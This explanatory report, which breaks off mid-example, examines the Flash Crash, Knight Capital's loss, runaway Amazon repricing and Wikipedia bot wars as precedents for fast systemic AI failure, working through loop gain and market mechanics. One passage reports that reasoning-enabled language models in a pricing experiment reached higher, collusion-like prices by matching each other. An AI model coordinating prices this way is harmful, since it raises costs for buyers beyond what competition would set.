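# Damage at machine speed from interacting programs: the Flash Crash, Knight Capital, Amazon repricing and Wikipedia bots as precedents for fast AI catastrophe

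## The four episodes and the claim that rests on them

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that automated systems could cause a disaster faster than people can respond, even if no program aimed at it. On this view, each system does a narrow job, but the output of one sets off the next, and together they produce a result nobody chose. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such an event a "decisive" systemic failure. They distinguish it from the more familiar risks that people will use AI to do harm and that an AI system will pursue goals its makers never intended. They argue that AI systems could do harm together even if each worked exactly as its designers meant, and compare this to the financial crisis of 2008, which grew out of many banks' individually reasonable choices.

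The evidence for this comes from much simpler software. Grey and Segerie cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, as a small-scale example of the same pattern. They reserve "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population, and trading software has never caused harm near that scale. So the argument extrapolates from an observed mechanism to a far larger version that nobody has seen. Three other well-documented episodes are relevant to this argument: a trading loss at the brokerage firm Knight Capital, a runaway book price on Amazon, and a long series of Wikipedia edits in which bots undid each other's work.

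### What happened

The Flash Crash took place on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and other traders' programs reacted to the selling. Berman (2010), an adviser at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share trading, reported in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the main contract fell 5% in five minutes, then recovered over the next ten. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Their staff counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before (CFTC and SEC, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, 2010). According to the SEC, exchanges later cancelled trades that far out of line. This undid part of the damage.

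Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, when its program for sending customers' orders to the exchanges kept trading after the exchanges had filled them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to 212 small customer orders, from which the program produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes.

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were pricing a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, with programs that each set a fixed multiple of the other seller's price. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen 2011), by a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, describes the price climbing day by day from about $1.7 million to the figure in the title. On 19 April one seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the other's soon followed. Eisen mentions no sale at the inflated prices, and used copies were available throughout from $35.54.

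On Wikipedia, volunteers run bots, programs that correct spelling, remove vandalism and maintain links. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and found pairs of bots that reverted each other, each restoring the version of a page that the other had replaced. Some of these exchanges lasted for years. Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times each on average, compared with 3 times for human editors reverting other humans. The harm was wasted edits, which made up a small share of what the bots did.

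### Programs, agents and loops

In this report, a program is any software that acts without a person approving each step. This covers something as simple as a garden sprinkler timer, as well as trading algorithms, Wikipedia bots and repricers (software that resets a seller's prices on Amazon). Tsvetkova and colleagues define a bot slightly more narrowly, requiring that it also run continuously and adapt to its surroundings. The CFTC's description of trading software mentions only that a strategy fixes the time, price and quantity of its orders in advance, and that such strategies often run without human intervention.

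A goal-directed agent chooses its actions because they serve an aim, and changes them when something blocks them. A taxi driver who finds the road closed takes another street, while a wind-up toy that meets a wall keeps pushing against it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a selling program has a target of a kind, the quantity its owner gives it to sell, and may speed up or slow down on the way there. But none of the programs in the four episodes aimed at a crash, a ruinous loss, an absurd price or an endless dispute over a page, and none had any way to get around a person who switched it off.

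When programs cause harm that none of them aims at, the usual proposed explanation is an interaction cascade, in which each program's output becomes another's input, so that the effect spreads or grows. Something similar happens when one dog barks, its neighbour hears and barks too, and soon every dog on the street is barking.

A cascade can run in one direction and end, but it becomes a feedback loop if its output returns as an input. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker creates such a loop, because the loudspeaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder and enters it again. Engineers call a loop positive when each pass reinforces the original change, whether or not the result is good. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day after the regulators' findings appeared, describes one in the big selling program of 6 May. The program set its selling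 rate by trading volume, and its own sales added to that volume, so it sold faster. How much of the crash this loop explains is disputed.

A loop runs away if its loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a quantity, is above 1. After *n* trips with gain *g*, a quantity that starts at *x* becomes *x* × *g*ⁿ. Twenty trips make it nearly seven times as large with a gain of 1.1, but leave only about an eighth of it with a gain of 0.9. Turning an amplifier down slightly can therefore silence a howling microphone by bringing the gain below 1. At a gain of exactly 1 the effect neither grows nor fades, as when two colleagues keep resetting the same office thermostat.

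Gain measures growth per trip around the loop, so growth per hour also depends on how long each trip takes. At a gain of 1.1, a quantity doubles in a little over seven trips. That is about a week if each trip takes a day, which gives someone time to notice, but only about seven seconds if each trip takes a second, which is too short for anyone to notice.

Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part of a system forces a change in another. Train wagons are tightly coupled, so a jolt at the engine reaches the last wagon almost at once. Cars on an open road are loosely coupled, because a driver who sees brake lights far ahead has time to decide what to do.

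### How a sale moves a price

The Flash Crash and the Knight loss happened on electronic exchanges, which are built around the order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose buyers of a share have offered to take ten at $100, ten more at $99 and another ten at $98. Someone who sells five shares gets $100 for each, and the price doesn't change. Someone who sells twenty-five at once uses up all the offers at $100 and $99 and half of those at $98, so the last trade is at $98 and the price has fallen by 2%. The price fell because the sale was large compared with the offers waiting for it, not because anyone learned something new about the company.

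Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. It can vanish without any sale if buyers withdraw their offers. If every buyer in the example except those at $100 left, the only offer for the eleventh share might be one cent. Dealers who had to quote a price but did not want to trade used to post such offers as placeholders, which traders call stub quotes. Because of these quotes, shares in sound companies could sell for a penny in May 2010.

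Liquidity is easy to confuse with trading volume, the amount that has changed hands. Two dealers who sell the same car back and forth ten times record ten sales, but they don't make it easier for anyone else to find a buyer. On the day of the Flash Crash, Berman reports, the number of contracts that buyers stood ready to take fell from about 100,000 in the morning to about 1,000 at the worst moment. Volume was very heavy throughout, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow, so a trader who watched only those two signs would have thought the market healthy.

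Anyone with a lot to sell therefore tries to break the order into pieces and give buyers time to come back. Much trading software exists to do this, and Knight's program did it too. The SEC's order against Knight uses the trade's terms, in which a customer's whole order is the "parent" and the pieces sent to the exchanges are its "children".

The contracts in the Flash Crash were futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something on a set later date at a price fixed now. For example, a farmer might agree in May to sell wheat for delivery in September. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about five hundred large US companies. Nobody can deliver an index, so the parties settle the difference in cash. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, because if the index falls, the gain on the futures helps offset the loss on the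 shares. The seller of 6 May was hedging in this way, with contracts worth about $55,000 each.

Investors can also buy the same index through a fund, the SPDR, whose shares trade on the stock exchange. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, counts one SPDR share as one five-hundredth of an E-mini contract. By that measure, futures volume was between about 3.7 and 7.7 times the fund's volume during the half hour around the crash. Because the two products follow one index, a trader can profit whenever their prices differ by buying the cheaper and selling the more expensive. Arbitragers do this for a living, and their trades tie the two markets closely together. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, blamed arbitragers' moves from one venue to the next for disruption that spread widely within minutes.

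Market makers help supply the liquidity in these markets. They stand ready both to buy and to sell, and they earn the difference between the two prices, as an airport currency booth does. They can stop quoting, and on 6 May many did. They told investigators that they could not be sure the prices they saw were real, and that even if the prices were real, they did not necessarily want to trade at them.

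A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade very often, in fractions of a second, and hold only small positions. Some of its orders wait in the order book for another trader to accept them, which adds liquidity, and others accept offers already there, which uses it up. According to Berman, 17 such firms took part in 40% to 50% of share trading by value on the day of the crash, about their usual proportion, and split their orders roughly evenly between adding liquidity and using it up.

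### How the episodes differ

The four episodes unfolded at very different speeds. The Flash Crash and the Knight loss took minutes, while the Amazon price took days to peak and some of the Wikipedia disputes lasted years, with about a month typically passing between reverts. So only the two trading episodes are relevant to the part of the claim about speed.

At Knight, the fault was within a single firm. A technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent the erroneous orders. The trades moved the prices of dozens of stocks, which affected other people, but the error did not need another firm's program to keep going. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. That conclusion concerns speed and has very little to do with interaction between programs.

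In the Amazon and Wikipedia episodes, the programs belonged to different owners who had not coordinated. Each program did roughly what its owner had set it to do, and the trouble came entirely from their interaction. It also developed slowly and did little damage. Only the Flash Crash combined speed, interaction and large-scale damage, and its causes are the ones researchers dispute most. The Amazon price is much easier to explain, because two multipliers, both of which Eisen could work out from the listed prices, account for nearly everything that happened.

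## Programs that set prices from each other's prices: Amazon, 2011

The two sellers traded on Amazon as profnath and bordeebook. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he worked out their pricing rules from the public listings alone. When he first looked, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's. The next day both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million, less than $5,000 apart, and by that evening bordeebook's was again 1.270589 times profnath's. Someone pricing by hand is unlikely to arrive at the same six decimals twice, so Eisen concluded that software was setting at least one of the prices. He kept watching and found that once a day profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook's rose to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

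Eisen could only guess at the owners' reasons. He thought profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, because it guaranteed that bordeebook would be the more expensive of the two. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with a long record, and bordeebook had about 125,000 customer ratings from the past year against profnath's 8,000. But Eisen preferred the explanation that bordeebook didn't have the book. It would have copied profnath's listing and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it would have had to charge more than that copy cost.

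Both habits were familiar in the used-book trade. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) describes how a novice who sees an obscure book on sale for $50 might ask $49 to look like the best bargain, or $55 to suggest a better copy. Gregory says some sellers use software to do both under different names. He worked for a bookseller that priced by hand, so he was describing competitors' methods from the outside.

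### Ten rounds to $23.7 million

Suppose bordeebook's price is *p*. Profnath's program sets its price to 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook's program then sets its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by the loop gain, 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. At that rate the price doubles in just under three rounds.

Bordeebook's price on the first day was $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post that retold the story. Starting from there, the two rules give these prices:

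| Rounds | Price calculated from the rules | Price Eisen reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds the calculation is about $40 too high, well within the error from rounding the two multipliers. Ten daily rounds also match the reported dates. CNN, as quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), reported that Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April.

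Nobody recorded how the price reached $2 million, but the sellers' pricing rules allow a rough estimate of how long it took. If bordeebook started at $134.97, its price after the reset on 19 April, it would have needed about 41 rounds to reach the price Eisen first saw. At one round a day, the climb would have begun in late February. The starting price makes little difference, since the climb takes about 45 rounds from $50 and about 39 from $200. This assumes that the sellers used the same multipliers at the same pace throughout, which nobody can check.

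Almost all the growth came from bordeebook's markup. Profnath undercut bordeebook's price by only 0.17% each time, and would have had to undercut it by more than 21% to stop the climb.

### When prices run away and when they settle

Each rule is harmless by itself. If a person fixes profnath's price at $100, bordeebook's program sets its own price at $127.06 and stops. If bordeebook's price is fixed at $100 instead, profnath's program stops at $99.83. The prices can keep rising only when each program sets its price from the other's.

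If two sellers set their prices at *a* and *b* times each other's, each round of repricing multiplies both prices by *ab*, the loop gain. Prices keep rising if *ab* is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would have a loop gain of about 0.9966, which would halve the price every 204 rounds. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) reports that Amazon's documentation allowed a price change every 20 minutes. At that rate the price would halve in under three days, compared with nearly seven months at one round a day.

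Prices rise much more slowly when the rules add or subtract a fixed amount. If one seller always asks $1 less than the other, and the other always asks $5 more, the price rises by $4 a round. At one round a day, it would take over sixteen thousand years to reach $23.7 million. Fixed amounts cause trouble sooner when prices fall, because the price has less far to go before it reaches zero. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could set their prices to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals'. Two sellers with that rule would lower the price by $2 a round, so a $20 price would reach zero in ten rounds.

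A price limit in either program would have stopped the increases. If bordeebook's owner had set a ceiling of $200, its price would have stopped there, and profnath's would have settled at $199.66. Eisen remarked that neither seller's software had a sanity check on its results, and Hern thought that competent users would have set an upper bound at which the software alerted a person.

On 19 April, the same link between the programs brought prices down. Once profnath's price dropped, bordeebook's rule lowered its own price to $134.97. Anderson (2011) wrote in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that profnath had noticed the problem, though Eisen says only that somebody did. The reset did not necessarily change the rules, and on 23 April Anderson found the book at $237.19. The old rules would have put bordeebook's price at about $217 after two rounds and $275 after three, so someone had probably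 changed something by then. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported on 26 April that profnath had dropped out. Bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

### One penny

Gregory thought most automated book prices ended up very low instead. He describes sellers rapidly undercutting each other until many used books sell for a penny and the sellers make their small profit on the postage. A shop that sells a new video game for a penny can't make up its loss that way.

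This happened to many shops on Amazon's British site on the evening of 12 December 2014. They used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that the tool, whose website described the service as "risk free", put their goods on sale for as little as 1p between 7 and 8 p.m. Customers noticed quickly, and Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014) reproduced a post from a shopper who had just bought an incense holder she didn't need.

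Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributed the prices to a "self-reinforcing loop" in the software. That may be right, but ABC7, an American television station, reported the head of RepricerExpress as saying only that his company was investigating the cause. The timing makes an ordinary undercutting war unlikely. If Amazon's 20-minute limit applied, a price could change only about three times in an hour, and each change would have had to cut it by more than 90% to take a £20 item down to a penny. So unless the slide began well before 7 p.m., the more likely cause is a fault in the tool itself, which would have affected every shop that relied on it at about the same time.

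Fortune reported individual losses of up to $30,000, and one video game retailer told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports the highest figure, from a merchant who claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours. Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, but it could not easily reverse those that had already shipped. The owner of a fancy dress company said she was still receiving penny orders and being charged fees on them, and that she expected to be bankrupt by the end of January.

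The harm was much greater than in 2011, even though the price changes were tiny by comparison. An absurdly high price drives customers away, so the seller loses little more than the sales it might have made, but an absurdly low one attracts them, and the seller loses money on every sale until someone notices. The fly book's pricing error lasted for weeks and cost almost nothing, whereas the low prices seriously damaged small shops within an hour.

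### How common these programs are

Chen and colleagues made the first large attempt to count the sellers who priced this way. They recorded sellers' prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes during two periods in 2014 and 2015. The first period ended four days before the penny sale. They looked for sellers whose prices closely followed one of three targets: the lowest price, the second lowest, or Amazon's own. To avoid counting coincidental matches, they included only sellers who had changed a product's price at least 20 times.

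They found 543 such sellers, 2.4% of all sellers in the data but 38% of those who had changed any price that often. The count depends on the cutoff, and rises to 918 with a minimum of ten changes. The researchers could not confirm that any particular seller used software. They chose best-selling products because these attract many competing sellers, so the figures don't describe Amazon as a whole.

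The sellers that Chen and colleagues found had good reason to undercut others. Amazon shows one seller's offer by default on each product page, in the Buy Box, and about 82% of sales go through it. The researchers found that a low price relative to other sellers was the best predictor of winning it. Of the sellers who followed the lowest price, 70% stayed within $1 of it. Others priced 15% to 30% above Amazon, which the researchers thought might reflect the commission of about 15% that Amazon charges outside sellers. Bordeebook's 27% markup would fall within that range.

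Even if both kinds of rule were in use, runaway prices were not common, probably in part because popular products have many sellers. A single copy at a fixed price is enough to limit the price set by every program that follows the lowest price. The fly book had only two new copies on offer, and each seller's program followed the other's price. Neither program seems to have taken the much cheaper used copies into account.

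Pricing software is also common outside Amazon. A 2017 European Commission report, cited in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), found that most online firms tracked their competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those firms used pricing software. That figure covers online firms in general, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.4% of Amazon sellers. Most of the software still seems to be simple. Hillenbrand and colleagues, citing later research, say that rule-based tools remain far more common in online retail than tools that learn.

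### High prices without a runaway

Much current research on pricing software concerns a different problem, that programs may keep prices steadily too high. Economists compare such prices with a competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews experiments in which programs that learn from their own profits came to charge more than this benchmark. It distinguishes explicit collusion, where firms agree on prices, from tacit collusion, where they coordinate without an agreement. Software can be used for either. Chen and colleagues mention a US prosecution of people who had used algorithms to collude explicitly, by fixing prices on Amazon.

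A learning program of this kind is closer to a goal-directed agent than either program in the fly book episode, because it tries prices and keeps those that earn more. This also makes runaway prices less likely. Bordeebook's program ignored whether anyone was buying, but a program that tracked its profits would tend to lower a price of $23 million because it would earn nothing at that price.

Sellers can also reach high prices with fixed rules. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of online retail data, finds that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they start using repricing tools, and that market prices fall by nearly 10%. To escape these price wars, tool makers developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to encourage rivals to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised prices by 11.4%.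 The resulting cycles of undercutting and resetting were still fairly rare in the data.

Hillenbrand and colleagues tested how the design of a pricing tool affects prices in an experiment with 966 people working in fixed pairs. Each person designed a pricing rule, and the two rules then competed over 50 rounds. The lower price won the sale, and a coin flip decided ties. Each pair did this five times. Prices had to be whole numbers from 2 to 10, so they could not rise without limit. Average prices were higher when the tool warned users about price wars, and highest when it also offered a one-click strategy of starting at 10 and then matching the other seller. Access to a neutral chatbot made no significant difference.

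Loop gain helps explain why matching works. If both sellers match each other, the gain is exactly 1, so the price stays where it started. Two sellers who start at 10 split the sales and earn an average of 5 each per round, while two who start at 2 earn 1 each. The experiment fits this explanation, since the higher averages came mostly from higher starting prices and more lenient rules, and prices within a game stayed roughly level after about the first ten rounds. A price cap doesn't solve this problem, because the sellers' prices stay below it.

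The researchers also ran the game with pairs of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on reached substantially higher prices than the human pairs, largely because they often chose to match. Models without it tended to undercut each other, and their prices stayed low.

It is less clear how far such results carry over to real markets, where people decide whether to use the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which pricing algorithms colluded when they faced each other. But when participants could choose whether to adopt one, the experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithms raised prices. Many participants adopted one at first, but fewer did as they gained experience.

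## Programs that sell faster when trading rises: the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Like the two Amazon repricers, the program that started selling at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010 followed a public number that its own actions changed, in this case the E-mini's trading volume over the previous minute. The market was already short of buyers.

### A nervous afternoon

Investors were worried about European government debt that day. The cost of insuring against a Greek default had risen, and at about 1 p.m. the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. Staff of the CFTC and SEC found that by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 2.5%. The VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing, had risen 22.5% since the market opened.

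Buyers were also becoming scarce. Standing offers to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Offers to buy the SPDR, the fund that follows the same index, fell less steeply, from about $275 million to $220 million.

The investor's order was worth about $4.1 billion, more than all the offers to buy then in the E-mini order book. That morning, it would have used up about two-thirds of the offers there. New offers normally replace old ones as trading goes on, so a crash wasn't inevitable. But the order could be filled only if many more buyers arrived, and how far the price fell would depend on how quickly they came.

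### An order without a price or a deadline

The regulators' staff did not name the investor. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* quotes a New York Times article in which officials identified the investor as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm said it sold because it feared the European crisis would spread to the United States.

An investor with this much to sell can arrange a single large trade through a dealer, have people enter the orders by hand, or use a program. The CFTC and SEC staff found only two single-day sales of this size or larger in the E-mini in the previous 12 months. The same investor made one of them, combining manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

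On 6 May the investor used one program, set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The New York Times reported that Barclays Capital supplied the widely used software and that the investor chose the settings. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, roughly 15 times as fast as on the earlier occasion.

A volume target of nine contracts in every hundred sensibly keeps a seller to a small part of the market and slows the selling automatically when others stop trading. The trouble came from setting no limits on price or time. A price limit 2% below the market would have stopped the program during the steepest part of the fall at the latest. A minimum duration of five hours would have held it to an average of 250 contracts a minute, whatever the volume.

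Either setting would have left the investor exposed for longer, since it was selling to protect itself against a further fall. The only explanation officials gave the New York Times for the rapid sale was that it was already late in the trading day. The stock exchanges were due to close less than 90 minutes later.

### The fall, minute by minute

At first the market absorbed the selling. Buyers included high-frequency traders and other market makers, investors who wanted to own the index, and arbitragers, who bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time. The high-frequency traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. As a group they seldom hold more than 3,000 or 4,000, so they had little room for more.

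Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., high-frequency traders stopped absorbing the investor's selling and added to it, selling about 2,000 of those contracts. CFTC and SEC staff estimated that the price fell about 3% in these four minutes.

They also began trading mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in the E-mini, but their combined holding grew by only about 200 contracts. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect, because each firm bought contracts and quickly resold them. The price fell another 1.7% in about the same 15 seconds, to 1,056 index points, its lowest of the day. By then the standing offers to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

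The E-mini's price fell more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the investor's program sold about 35,000 contracts. All the investors who were reducing their holdings for longer than a few minutes, including this one, sold more than 80,000 on balance, while those adding to their holdings bought only about 50,000. The selling was about 15 times as large as in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days, and the buying about 10 times as large. So buyers did respond to the falling price, but not fast enough to match the selling.

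That left a gap of about 30,000 contracts for short-term traders to fill. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. They found that firms whose business is buying and reselling within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. Other traders must therefore have filled most of the gap, probably in large part arbitragers, who would have passed the selling on to the share market.

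This limit helps explain how a price can crash without bad news. A market maker that already holds as much as it wants will buy more only at a lower price, to make up for the extra risk. If a seller keeps selling faster than longer-term buyers arrive, market makers will demand a bigger discount on each further contract.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared how high-frequency traders and slower market makers behaved on ordinary days and during the crash. On ordinary days, the market makers tended to buy during seconds when the price was falling, which helps to steady it, while the high-frequency traders tended to sell. The high-frequency traders kept to this pattern during the crash, but the market makers' behaviour changed. The fast programs don't seem to have malfunctioned, but their usual behaviour was much less helpful in these conditions.

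### Why volume was a poor guide

In a calm market, volume usually rises because more people want to buy and sell, so a program that sells more when volume is high will often find more buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to each other rather than from new buyers, but the program counted all of it.

The 14 seconds of hot-potato trading show the size of the error. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, which would have raised the program's target for the following minute by between 1,200 and 2,400 contracts. The figure depends on whether the regulators' staff counted a contract that one such firm sold to another once or twice. Over those 14 seconds, these firms had taken on only about 200 contracts for themselves.

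The program's own sales also raised the volume, which is the loop *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* described. A simplified model shows how strong the loop could be. Others would trade *U* contracts a minute without the program, and each contract the program sells leads to *a* contracts of trading, including the sale itself. So *a* is 1 if nobody resells the contract, and 6 if it is resold five times within the minute.

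When the program sells *S* contracts a minute, total volume is *U* + *aS*, so the 9% rule gives

*S* = 0.09(*U* + *aS*), which means *S* = 0.09*U* / (1 − 0.09*a*).

The loop gain is 0.09*a*, because each extra contract sold in one minute creates *a* contracts of volume, which adds 0.09*a* contracts to the next minute's sales. The table uses an invented outside volume of 20,000 contracts a minute.

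| Contracts of trading per contract sold (*a*) | Loop gain | Selling rate as a share of outside volume | Contracts sold per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | about 1,980 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 | about 2,470 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.20 | about 3,910 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | no steady rate | rises every minute |

With *a* at 6, the program would sell 1,800 contracts in the first minute, because it would be responding only to other people's trading. It would sell 2,772 in the next minute, then 3,297, then 3,580, with each increase smaller than the last. After about five minutes it would be close to a steady rate of 3,910 contracts a minute, so the loop would roughly double its selling.

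A true runaway requires *a* above about 11, where the loop gain passes 1. Each contract the program sold would have to cause more than ten further trades, minute after minute. That would be hard to sustain even with hot-potato trading, because some contracts soon reach an investor who keeps them, which ends the chain. The bigger danger lies just below the threshold, where a small rise in reselling produces a large rise in sales. The selling rate rises by about a quarter when *a* goes from 1 to 3 trades per contract, but more than quadruples when *a* goes from 6 to 10.

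We can't work out *a* from the program's actual speed. Selling 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes at 9% of volume implies total trading of about 830,000 contracts, or roughly 42,000 a minute. That rate could come from 38,000 contracts a minute of outside trading with no reselling, or from 19,000 a minute with *a* at 6. The first is plausible on such a turbulent day.

The price depended on whether buyers were ready to trade, as well as on how fast the program sold. The program had about 40,000 contracts left when the price reached its lowest point, and sold them in the next six minutes or so, while the price was rising. It was then selling about two and a half times as fast as during the fall, but buyers were ready to trade again. Prosecutors later blamed a different trader for part of the crash.

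### From futures to shares

Arbitragers carried some of the selling from the E-mini into the share market. Suppose the E-mini trades at 1,100 index points and the fund at a price equivalent to 1,104. An arbitrager buys one contract for $55,000 and sells a matching 500 fund shares for $55,200. Whichever way the index then moves, gains on one position offset losses on the other, so the arbitrager keeps the $200 difference, less costs.

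In a falling market, this trade spreads the selling from the E-mini to the fund. The arbitrager's purchase supports the price of the E-mini, but the matching sale lowers the price of the fund. Arbitragers can also sell the index's shares directly, and the firms that CFTC and SEC staff interviewed reported selling the fund, baskets of shares and other index products. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the fund fell by about 3%, as did the E-mini. By 2:45:27 the fund had fallen by more than 6%.

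If arbitragers bought the 24,000 or so contracts that the market makers and high-frequency traders had no room for, they needed to sell about $1.3 billion of shares in a short time to match. Buy orders for the SPDR fund were worth only $220 million at 2:30 p.m., and at the low point they covered about 600,000 shares, enough to offset about 1,200 contracts, so most of the selling would have had to go into individual shares.

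Information, as well as arbitrage, linked the markets. CME Group points out that index futures usually reflect new information before share prices do. A share trader who sees the E-mini plunge therefore has good reason to suspect that there is news, even if the cause is only a shortage of buyers in the futures market.

Share prices fell at almost every large company. A separate study of the day's effects on shareholders, also called *The Flash Crash*, found that shares in 18 of the 30 companies in the Dow fell by at least 5% between 2:40 and 2:50 p.m. Shares in the other 12 fell by at least 2.3%.

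### Precautions that removed the buyers

These falls were alarming but not absurd, and for most shares they ended within minutes. A smaller group of shares and funds kept falling after 2:45 p.m., while the E-mini and the SPDR fund were recovering. The CFTC and SEC staff treated this as a second shortage of buyers, and traced it largely to steps that trading firms had taken to protect themselves.

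Many firms that quote share prices had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. This is a sensible precaution, because a sudden fall of 5% may mean that the firm's data are wrong or its software is faulty, and a firm that keeps trading may lose a great deal before anyone notices. But a pause also withdraws the firm's offers to buy.

If one firm out of ten pauses because its own data feed has failed, the other nine can still buy. On 6 May the firms were all watching the same falling prices, so many of them paused at about the same time. Each pause reduced that firm's own risk, but together the pauses left fewer firms to buy.

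The people who then had to decide whether to restart the systems had reasons to be slow. They doubted the prices, and they had to check how much their firms had already lost and how much more risk they could take. Some worried that their systems could not cope with the number of orders. Others told the staff they feared a disaster they hadn't yet heard about, because prices were falling in so many markets at once.

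They also worried that the exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Suppose a firm buys a share for $10 during the crash and sells it for $30 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own, and may have to buy one for $40 to deliver to the buyer. This made it risky to buy at very low prices, and that buying would have stopped the fall.

Some firms came back with a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, or offered to trade smaller amounts. A significant number withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume in the affected shares had risen nearly tenfold, and their staff could keep up with only some of those shares. Some high-frequency traders in shares kept trading, while others cut back or stopped.

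Ordinary investors' sell orders added to the pressure. Wholesale dealers often buy these shares themselves instead of sending the orders to an exchange, then resell the shares later or match them with another customer's purchase. That afternoon many of these dealers stopped buying and sent most or all of the orders to the public exchanges, which kept them from owning shares whose price was collapsing. There the orders competed for the few remaining offers to buy.

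The New York Stock Exchange also had a precaution. When a share's price moved quickly, it slowed trading in that share to give more buyers time to arrive, but other exchanges kept trading it at full speed. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published 12 days after the crash, describes two views of the slowdown. Some people thought it sent orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers and made the fall worse. Others thought it gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

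The same document describes a rule that let an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Two exchanges used it against NYSE Arca, the main exchange for funds like the SPDR, shortly before 2:40 p.m. This protected their customers from delays but also cut them off from the offers there. The staff had not established how much difference this made.

### Stop-loss orders and stub quotes

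Many investors limit their losses with a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price drops to a chosen level. The simplest kind then becomes a market order, which accepts the best price available, however low. This works well for one investor selling into a busy market. When many investors have set such orders at nearby prices and buyers are scarce, one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

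Suppose a share trades at $40. Buyers have offered to take 300 shares at each whole-dollar price from $39 down to $35. The only bid below that is a stub quote of one cent, a placeholder from a dealer who doesn't want to trade. Three investors each have a stop-loss order to sell 500 shares, triggered at $39, $38 and $37 respectively.

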